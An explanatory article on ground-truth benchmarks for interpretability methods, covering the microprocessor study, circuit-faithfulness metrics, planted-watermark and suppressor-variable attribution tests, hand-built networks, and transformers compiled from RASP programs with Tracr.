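# Ground-truth benchmarks for interpretability methods: how systems with known mechanisms are built and where they can mislead

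## What a ground-truth benchmark is and why interpretability needs one

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain why a neural network gives a particular output. Some of its methods identify the words in a prompt that most affected the answer, and others identify the parts of the network that do a particular job. A ground-truth benchmark tests such methods on a system whose workings the testers already know, usually because they built it. They run the method without using that knowledge, then score its answer against how the system actually works.

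Interpretability needs such tests because a wrong explanation can easily pass for a right one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a model makes decisions about texts and a companion program supposedly highlights the words that drove each decision. The program actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People trust the right decisions more because those highlights look sensible, so they do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone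 who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Every number in a neural network is open to inspection, but the numbers alone don't give people an explanation they can use. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that one can walk through every operation a model performs and still not know whether it treats all groups fairly. Ordinary models also come with no authoritative explanation against which to check a proposed one. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

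### The microprocessor study

Neuroscience has the same problem with brains, and it produced an early demonstration of what a known system can reveal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, as though it were an animal. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which made an accurate simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. Textbooks already described how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold a byte each, and the arithmetic unit.

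Jonas and Kording first used a clustering algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into several types by their connections. Some of the types matched real functions, such as storing a digital state, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the clusters gave no way to infer the computation from the anatomy. They then simulated lesions by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and recorded whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. For those 186, the lesions showed only that one game could not start without a given transistor. A neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors, but transistors implement simple functions such as adding, not individual games.

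The recordings were no more informative. Some transistors switched at a rate that tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as visual neurons respond to an image, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they show had no direct connection with brightness. Pairs of transistors were weakly correlated, while larger groups were strongly correlated. This pattern is also seen in real brains, but here it came from very simple interactions. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.

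Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, detected the registers' influence on the accumulator (the register that holds running results) but, in Pitfall, missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, factorising the activity of all the transistors into six components recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal, which are real but explain little about how the chip processes information.

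Most of these results were accurate measurements but failed as explanations, and Jonas and Kording could tell only because, as *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* puts it in discussing the study, "the answer was known a priori". They agree that a chip is not a brain, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand: it has no noise and far fewer modules, and an experimenter can manipulate any part of it. They also concede that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Another weakness is that "fell short of understanding" is a judgement, since the study did not quantify how close each method came.

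### Inside a transformer

Most of the benchmarks for neural networks concern transformers, the design behind current language models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's list separately. Neither overwrites the list. Both add to it, so that after layer *l* a token's list is

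*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*),

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *f* that of the MLP. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's total into a probability for every possible next token.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input, such as the residual stream at the word "dog" after the third layer. A *feature* is a direction or variable in the activations that stands for one property. The word "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In *superposition*, a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. For instance, three features can share a two-dimensional space as arrows 120 degrees apart, but then reading one of them also picks up traces of the other two. A *circuit* is the subset of components and connections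 that carries out a particular task. For example, if "urs" followed "Mr D" earlier in a text, one attention head can record which token came before "urs", and a second head can use that record to predict "urs" when "Mr D" appears again.

A simple example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network that adds three numbers, illustrates the vocabulary of experiments. The network might add the first two numbers, keep the third aside, and then add it to their sum. We can write this hypothesis as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for computing each from others: S = first + second, W = third, output = S + W. On the input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9.

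Suppose one hidden unit holds S as a plain number. *Ablation* means replacing that unit's activation to see what depends on it. On the input [1, 3, 5], replacing it with zero should lower the output from 9 to 5. Replacing it with an average, such as 6.5, the mean of S on this input (4) and on [4, 5, 6] (9), should change the output to 11.5. An *interchange intervention* instead uses the unit's value from one particular other input. If the 9 from [4, 5, 6] is put into the run on [1, 3, 5], the causal model gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also gives 14, that is evidence that the unit plays the role of S. A network that added correctly by some other route would get every ordinary sum right but could still fail this test. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer interchange interventions, citing the argument that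 zeros and averages push a network into states it would never otherwise reach.

### Faithfulness is not ground truth

When nobody knows the true circuit, researchers measure what they can. They keep the proposed circuit, ablate everything else, and compare the result with the full model. Circuit research calls this measurement faithfulness, which is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's use of the word: they named the goal, and the measurement is a stand-in for it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

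faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty)).

Here *m* measures performance on the task, for example how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one. "Empty" is the network with every component ablated. If *m* is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty network, faithfulness is 0.75.

Nothing in the formula refers to the true mechanism, so very different circuits can get perfect scores for matching behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and the units in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average.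 Nobody can run such a count on a large model, but they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

The second problem is that ablation changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model on fresh prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models, the higher-scoring circuit agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In networks with a known circuit, some candidates scored above the true circuit despite reproducing much less of the behaviour. Geng and colleagues then took 100 of the wrong rankings and restored some of the signals that ablation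 had replaced, which corrected 96 of them. Agreement with the full model is also a behavioural measure, so the study shows that two behavioural measures can conflict but does not measure how far a circuit is from the true mechanism.

To grade a method that finds circuits, testers need a list of the components that really belong to the circuit. Taking that list from earlier human analysis of a real model is risky. Conmy and colleagues graded methods against published circuits and called such metrics imperfect. One of those circuits explains how a small language model completes the documentation of a Python function. When Geng and colleagues tested it, it matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time, and three of the four automatic methods did slightly better on average. The alternative is to build a network that follows a circuit chosen in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues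 (2024) did this in *InterpBench*, a set of 86 transformers trained to follow given circuits. They argue that one can trust a procedure for checking circuits only after seeing it tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits of the models people care about.

### Precision, recall and AUROC by hand

When the true components are known, finding a circuit becomes a classification task. Conmy and colleagues classify each edge, a connection between two components, as in the circuit or out of it. For example, a toy network might have four edges, A, B, C and D, of which only A and B belong to the planted circuit. A method gives each edge an importance score.

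| Edge | In the planted circuit? | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| C | no | 0.6 |
| B | yes | 0.5 |
| D | no | 0.1 |

To turn the scores into a circuit, someone has to choose a cut-off. If we keep the top two edges, the proposed circuit is A and C. Precision, the share of chosen edges that are true, is then 1/2, and so is recall, the share of true edges that were chosen. If we keep the top three, precision rises to 2/3 and recall to 1, even though the method is the same.

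AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a single cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made of one true edge and one false edge, in which the true edge has the higher score. The pairs here are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, and only B–C is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. The curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included as the cut-off moves down the list. Here it goes up to 0.5 at A, right to 0.5 at C, up to 1 at B and right to 1 at D. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the same value as the pair count gives.

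Random scores average an AUROC of 0.5. With only two true and two false edges, a random ranking gets a perfect score one time in six. Chance has less effect in larger networks. Mueller and colleagues trained a model around a known circuit for completing a sentence. The sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off just as John is giving something away, so the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. On this model, random scores reached an AUROC of 0.44 and the best method reached 0.81.

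One result from Mueller and colleagues shows why it matters to know the true circuit. Edge activation patching measures the effect of each edge directly, by swapping in its activation from another input. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, it ranked first on a score based on faithfulness. On the model with the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, well below chance. The two scores come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran this slow method on too few examples, so the gap does not prove that faithfulness was misleading in GPT-2. But how well a method does on one kind of score is a poor guide to how well it does on the other.

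### The parts of a benchmark

Every ground-truth benchmark starts from a planted mechanism, which is a rule, circuit or behaviour that the builders put into the test system. It also needs a contrast, meaning two inputs or conditions whose difference the method has to explain. The microprocessor study had a known mechanism but a poor contrast, because its three video games differed in too many ways.

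It also lacked a score, such as AUROC, and a baseline, which is the score a trivial method would get. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that automatic scores for verbal descriptions of features can be high even when the features come from random structure, so without a random baseline a high score can be mistaken for success.

A benchmark also assumes that results on the test system carry over to real models. Jonas and Kording relied on this assumption when they asked how methods that cannot cope with a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain. They inferred failure on a hard system from failure on an easy one, which is fairly safe as long as the easy system really is easier. Benchmarks usually have to support an inference from success on the test system to success on real models. This inference is much weaker, because a system built to have a known answer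 may lack the things that make real models hard to explain, such as superposition.

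## Datasets in which the important inputs are known

The oldest ground-truth benchmarks use a dataset in which only certain inputs can help predict the label. Researchers train a model on it in the ordinary way and check whether an explanation points to those inputs. These benchmarks mostly test *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap.

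With ordinary data, a heatmap that highlights the sky behind a bird could mean that the model relies on the sky or that the heatmap is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues make this point in *Unifying VXAI* (2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations.

### Planted watermarks

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Most of its patients have cancer, so a model could learn to rely on the stamp instead of the tissue. Adding such a mark to a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the tissue also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A model trained on those images could do well using the animal alone, but the benchmark's builders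 assumed that it relied only on the background.

To ensure that an accurate model has to use the watermark, Zhou and colleagues reassign the labels before adding it. Each image keeps its label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, and nothing in the original image helps to predict them. Zhou and colleagues then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that gets more than 95% of a large test set right must be using the watermark.

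A model can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence. If positive images have a mark along the top edge and negative ones have a mark along the bottom, it can recognise a negative image by its unmarked top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any pixel that a planted change could have affected, even if that pixel is unaltered in the image being explained.

Researchers trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species. Each pair had one of five planted cues: a watermark, blurring, noise, a change in brightness or a shift in hue. In the 70% of runs that passed 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the affected region. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates an input's effect by averaging over many combinations of the other inputs. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP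 put an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with about 40% for random scores. Its success depended strongly on the type of cue.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have been using the articles. People often treat a model's attention weights, which set how much it takes from each word, as an explanation of its output. In this classifier, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

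In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the real articles were in the first half, attention averaged 15.9% on them and 5.9% on the decoys over 11 training runs. When they were in the second half, the averages were 12.0% and 12.6%. The apparent preference for the real articles disappeared when they were moved, although the runs varied so much that these averages are only a rough guide.

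Changing the kind of evidence can reverse a ranking of methods. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) tested existing language models on sentences where grammar determines which words matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the choice of "are" over "is" depends on "keys". Serrano compared two scores based on the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in an input. One score is the gradient's size, and the other multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word. Each score ranks the words in a sentence, and the test measures how far down the ranking the first word that matters appears.

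For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the gradient's size reached the evidence after 35% of the preceding tokens on average, compared with 54% for the product and 53% for a random order. Serrano then had the model name the protagonist of a book, with the title as the evidence. On this task the product did better than the gradient's size, at 24% against 34%, but a random order did better than both, at 21%. The ranking of the two methods also reversed on Mistral, another open model. But replacing the odd-sounding grammar sentences with more natural ones did not change which method Serrano would recommend.

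### Suppressor variables

Zhou and colleagues' coin-flip labels leave the planted cue as the only thing that predicts the label. In real data, inputs often depend on one another, and a model may then need an input that predicts nothing by itself. An example adapted from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows how. Let *z* be +1 or −1, and let the label *y* equal *z*. The model does not see *z*. It sees two inputs,

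*x*₁ = *z* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*,

where *n* is noise that has nothing to do with *z*. If *n* is also +1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

| *y* = *z* | *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

*x*₂ alone can't predict the label, since each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. *x*₁ alone determines the label in two cases, but a model has to guess in the two where *x*₁ is 0, so its accuracy averages 75%. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ always gives the correct label. The best model therefore gives *x*₂ a weight of −1, even though *x*₂ is uncorrelated with *y*.

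Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a *suppressor variable*, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

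### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin regards any credit given to *x*₂ as an error. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) propose that a method should give importance only to inputs that have a statistical association with the target. They list SHAP and plain gradients among the popular methods that break this rule. They argue that credit for a suppressor misleads people who use explanations, because a suppressor has no connection with the outcome they care about. Doctors want to check that a model relies on signs of disease, scientists want to find new causes, and people refused a loan want to know what to change.

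A natural reply is that the model does use *x*₂. In the first row of the table, changing *x*₂ from 1 to −1 while keeping *x*₁ at 2 raises the output from 1 to 3. Anyone checking whether the sex entered on a form can change a diagnosis would want to know about such an effect.

Haufe and colleagues reply that examples like this one make it unclear what "using" an input means. In the data, *x*₂ never changes alone. If the noise changes from 1 to −1, *x*₁ also falls from 2 to 0, and the output stays at 1. The pair (2, −1), which gave an output of 3, never occurs in the dataset.

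Both sides are right, but one is describing the data and the other the model. In this example, only *x*₁ carries information about the label, while the model uses both *x*₁ and *x*₂ in its calculation. Wilming and colleagues write down both sets of inputs before choosing the one based on the data as their standard.

That choice can decide which method scores higher. Reading importance from the weights, 1 and −1, correctly shows that the model uses both inputs, but wrongly implies that *x*₂ on its own is related to the target. The activation pattern instead uses the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the table this is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, which correctly reflects the data but misses the model's use of *x*₂.

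Each standard also has its own weakness. In XOR with random inputs, neither input alone is associated with the answer, although the two together determine it. Taken literally, Haufe and colleagues' rule forbids crediting either. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which shares their concern about irrelevant inputs, similarly objects that combinations of variables can carry information that no single variable has. Meanwhile, we can learn little about the world from the truth about the model. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of evidence in another with independent inputs.

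Research into how a network produces its output needs to establish which inputs the model uses. A dataset alone cannot establish this, because a trained model need not use every informative input. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) therefore trains models on simulated images and then verifies what they rely on. Label reassignment deals with the same problem by making the inputs that carry information about the label nearly the same as those the model uses. A small difference may remain. If the planted cue is a change of brightness in one part of an image, the model could use the surrounding pixels to estimate how bright that part would normally be. Those pixels would then be suppressors, and Zhou and colleagues' score would count attribution to them as a mistake.

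### From linear to non-linear images

Wilming and colleagues turned the suppressor example into a benchmark by adding three images: a pattern that depends on the class, a distractor pattern that does not, and noise. They trained linear classifiers on the resulting images and found that most of the methods they tested could not distinguish the class pixels from the suppressors. Activation patterns were among the best performers, which is unsurprising because they measure almost the same association that the benchmark uses to define the truth.

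Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the idea to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images show tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the linear task, a T at the top left means one class and an L at the bottom right means the other. A second task multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it, and a third moves and rotates the shapes at random. In the XOR task, both shapes always appear. They are both lighter or both darker than the background in one class, and one is lighter and the other darker in the other class.

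The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar. A pixel just outside a shape then becomes a suppressor, because it gives the model information about the background under the shape.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with baselines that ignore the model, including a Laplace filter, which marks edges. Smoothing the background lowered most methods' scores. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. No method was best in every setting, and the task affected the ranking. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did best on XOR but did worse once the shapes moved. Scores also differed between network designs that classified the images about equally well.

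The way Clark and colleagues built the images may explain some of this. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the moving task, this made the shapes stand out more than most real objects do, which probably helped the edge filter. XOR also required a broader definition of ground truth. Any single pixel of a shape is light or dark equally often in both classes, so it has no association with the label by itself. Clark and colleagues count it as important because they also accept inputs that relate to the target "by construction".

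### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

The edge filter's success also raises a doubt about watermark tests, because a heatmap may highlight a watermark for being conspicuous, regardless of what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that some methods produce heatmaps that depend on neither the model nor its training data.

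Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by varying whether the same watermark helped to tell cats from dogs during training. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so its presence suggested a dog. In the second, half of each had the watermark, which made it useless for classification. The third had no watermarks.

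The models trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on images where the watermark was also useful, but fell to 0.79 on images where it was equally common among cats and dogs. Models trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on both kinds of image.

A good attribution method should therefore give very different results for these models, but the results of the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested hardly differed. For each method, the researchers divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the test image had the watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark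 had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures contained the same information and the models classified them just as well. With the original scale, all five methods gave the watermark extra attribution. With the reversed scale, only two still did so for the models that relied on the watermark. The other three, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave it less attribution than the same area received without a watermark. If a benchmark scored methods by whether they highlighted the watermark, these three would pass or fail depending on which brightness scale was used.

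This weakens the evidence from Zhou and colleagues' watermark tests. They made sure their models used the watermark but did not compare them with models for which the same watermark was irrelevant, so a method could have scored well just by responding to bright or sharp-edged patches. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and used the methods' default settings. With other networks or settings, the methods might respond more to what the model has learned.

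### Small networks with weights set by hand

All of these tests depend on training to produce a model that uses the right inputs. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) remove that uncertainty by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted inputs or letting one input cancel another. For most of these networks, the correct attribution for an input is the change in output when that input is set to zero.

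For a network that only adds up weighted inputs, this equals the input's weight times its value. In the first row of the suppressor table, *x*₁ would get 2 and *x*₂ would get −1. XAI-Units therefore scores methods against what the model computes, and a method that ignored *x*₂ would score lower.

Researchers can use exact answers to catch programming mistakes. One network has inputs that cannot affect its prediction, so their attribution should be zero. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on this network. Lee and colleagues traced this error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting the mistake reduced the error to zero.

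Lee and colleagues' rule of replacing inputs with zero does not always match their stated goals. Another of their networks tests whether methods notice a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0, and they say a good method should give this input a non-zero score. But replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so their formula gives the input a score of 0, and a method that overlooks it is marked correct.

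When inputs interact, knowing all the weights is not enough to determine the correct attribution. Suppose a normal temperature adds 3 points to a patient's health score, but adds nothing if the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. For a patient with a normal temperature who has taken the drug, XAI-Units removes the drug first, which raises the score from 0 to 3, so the drug gets an attribution of −3. It then removes the temperature, which lowers the score from 3 to 0, so the temperature gets 3. If it removed the temperature first, the score would stay at 0 throughout, and both inputs would get 0.

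The order in which inputs are removed affects how the methods rank. Lee and colleagues report that gradient-based methods give zero to both inputs in such a conflict, and Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks of this kind, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which averages over different orders of adding inputs. Under the opposite order of removal, the zeros would be correct and Integrated Gradients would have the lower error.

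Training the network instead of building it by hand also changes the ranking. A version of LIME, which approximates the model with a simple linear one, beat Integrated Gradients by 0.092 to 0.175 on the same hand-built networks, but lost to it by 0.060 to 0.113 on networks that learned the task from data. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients fall to zero. The trained networks also make mistakes on the task, but the benchmark still grades against the hand-built network's answers, so some of the measured error may come from the networks rather than the methods.

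## Transformers compiled from a written program

Lee and colleagues could set weights by hand because each of their networks did only one simple thing. For a transformer that works in several steps, it is easier to write a short program and use a compiler, which is software that translates the program into weights that make the transformer carry it out. The program is then the planted mechanism.

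### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which allows only the kinds of operation a transformer can perform. A RASP program starts with the sequence of input tokens and the sequence of their positions, numbered from 0. It computes further sequences of the same length from these until it reaches the output.

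*Element-wise* operations treat each position separately. For instance, adding 1 to the positions [0, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. In a transformer, the MLPs perform these operations.

Two operations, which together correspond to an attention head, move information between positions. *Select* applies a rule to every pair of positions and records which pairs satisfy it. For each position, *aggregate* then averages the sequence's values at the positions it selected. Suppose each position selects all earlier ones, and the sequence is [1, 2, 3]. The first position has none to select, so its result is 0 by convention. The second gets 1, and the third gets the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. If each position instead selects the one equally far from the other end, aggregating the tokens reverses the input, so "hey" becomes "yeh".

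RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for sorting, counting and checking brackets, but did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. Their software could calculate how many layers and heads a program needs, but they still had to train a network to get a working one. In one experiment, they also trained the network's attention patterns to match the program's.

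### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, removed the training. Their compiler, also called Tracr, calculates the weights directly from a RASP program.

The compiler first lists the values each variable in the program can take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length.

Tracr then assigns each variable one or more dimensions of the residual stream. A categorical variable, such as the token, gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. No two variables share a dimension, and each variable keeps its dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it.

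Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. It turns an element-wise operation into an MLP, which works as a lookup table for categories. For numbers, the MLP divides the input range into intervals and returns a stored value for each.

A select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head. A head scores every pair of positions, then converts the scores into weights that are proportional to *e*^score and sum to 1. By default, Tracr gives selected pairs a score of 100 and all others 0, so the selected positions share almost all the weight equally. Because the weights sum to 1, a head must put weight somewhere even when the rule selects nothing. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50. The marker gets almost all the weight when the rule selects nothing, and almost none otherwise.

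This construction limits which programs Tracr accepts. In RASP, a programmer can join two rules with "or". Adding the two rules' scores would give 200 to a position that satisfies both and 100 to a position that satisfies only one, so the first position would take nearly all the attention weight instead of an equal share. Tracr disallows such combinations, so programmers have to rewrite some programs. Lindner and colleagues still compiled a program for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper.

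Finally, Tracr places each operation in a later layer than the operations it depends on. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, so some layers may compute nothing.

### One program worked through

Lindner and colleagues' main example, frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one. The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
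frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs. The model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the program needs only one of each. On the input x, a, c, x, the two layers the program needs write the following numbers.

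| Position | Token | First MLP writes is_x | Positions selected | Second attention layer writes frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer writes nothing. The first MLP reads the token at each position and writes is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. The head in the second attention layer attends by position. At "a", it gives a score of 100 to positions 0 and 1, 0 to the two later positions and 50 to the start marker. Positions 0 and 1 therefore each get a weight of almost exactly one half, while the marker gets about 10⁻²². The head writes the weighted average of is_x, 1/2, into the frac_prevs dimension. The last MLP adds nothing, and the model outputs the four fractions.

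Researchers can also use the program to predict the effect of an intervention. Changing is_x from 0 to 1 at "a" should change the output to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, because the head now averages 1, 1, 0 and 1.

### What is known and what is unnatural

For a compiled model, researchers know which variable each dimension holds, what each component computes and which components do nothing. They can also vary the mechanism while keeping the behaviour fixed. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that compute the same outputs in different ways. One detects an "a" followed by a "b" with a single joint rule. The two networks' outputs matched at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters made from "a" and "b". A good interpretability method should distinguish such networks, even though behavioural tests cannot.

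The weights, however, are very different from those of a trained transformer. Gupta and colleagues list three differences: most of the weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the model uses only a small part of its activations for the task. In frac_prevs, half of the layers do nothing, and only three of the twelve input dimensions are non-zero at any of the four tokens. Each variable also has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so anyone can read its value directly.

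*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr assumes a residual stream without normalisation, MLPs with bias terms and a fixed code for each position, assumptions that many current language models violate. RASP also produces a definite answer rather than the probabilities a language model gives. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in real models often work by making some tokens more likely and others less, which RASP cannot express.

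Compiled transformers may resemble trained ones more in their programs than in their weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part that was enough for the task. They often recovered simple programs from transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training. These networks learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how much of a large language model resembles a RASP program.

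Compiled weights are regular enough for a neural network to learn to decompile them. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trained a model to recover RASP code from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They added a single matrix that every layer uses to convert between the original dimensions and the smaller stream when it reads and writes. They trained only this matrix, penalising wrong outputs and any departure from the original model's values at each layer.

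The frac_prevs model can be compressed from 14 dimensions to six without hurting performance. In a version with eight, the variables that matter for the task mostly kept their own dimensions, while the position variables shared overlapping directions, as in superposition. The compression discarded the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which are interchangeable in this program.

Compression can also change the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compressed a transformer compiled from a program that sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and moving it to the corresponding place. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original gives each possible target place its own dimension, while the compressed model seems to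 store the place as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer matched the model's mechanism exactly, even though training had rewarded the model for staying close to the original.

A smaller residual stream also doesn't guarantee much superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the estimated number of features a network effectively uses with its number of dimensions. Compiled models for reversing and sorting settled at 12 and 10 features, as did transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. The reversal model originally had 45 dimensions, so most of them were redundant. When the researchers removed still more dimensions, the models lost features and eventually failed, instead of packing several features into each dimension. The proposed reason is that superposition works only when most features are inactive on most inputs, because otherwise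 they interfere too much. This fits Lindner and colleagues' result for positions, since a token has only one position and all the other position features are inactive.

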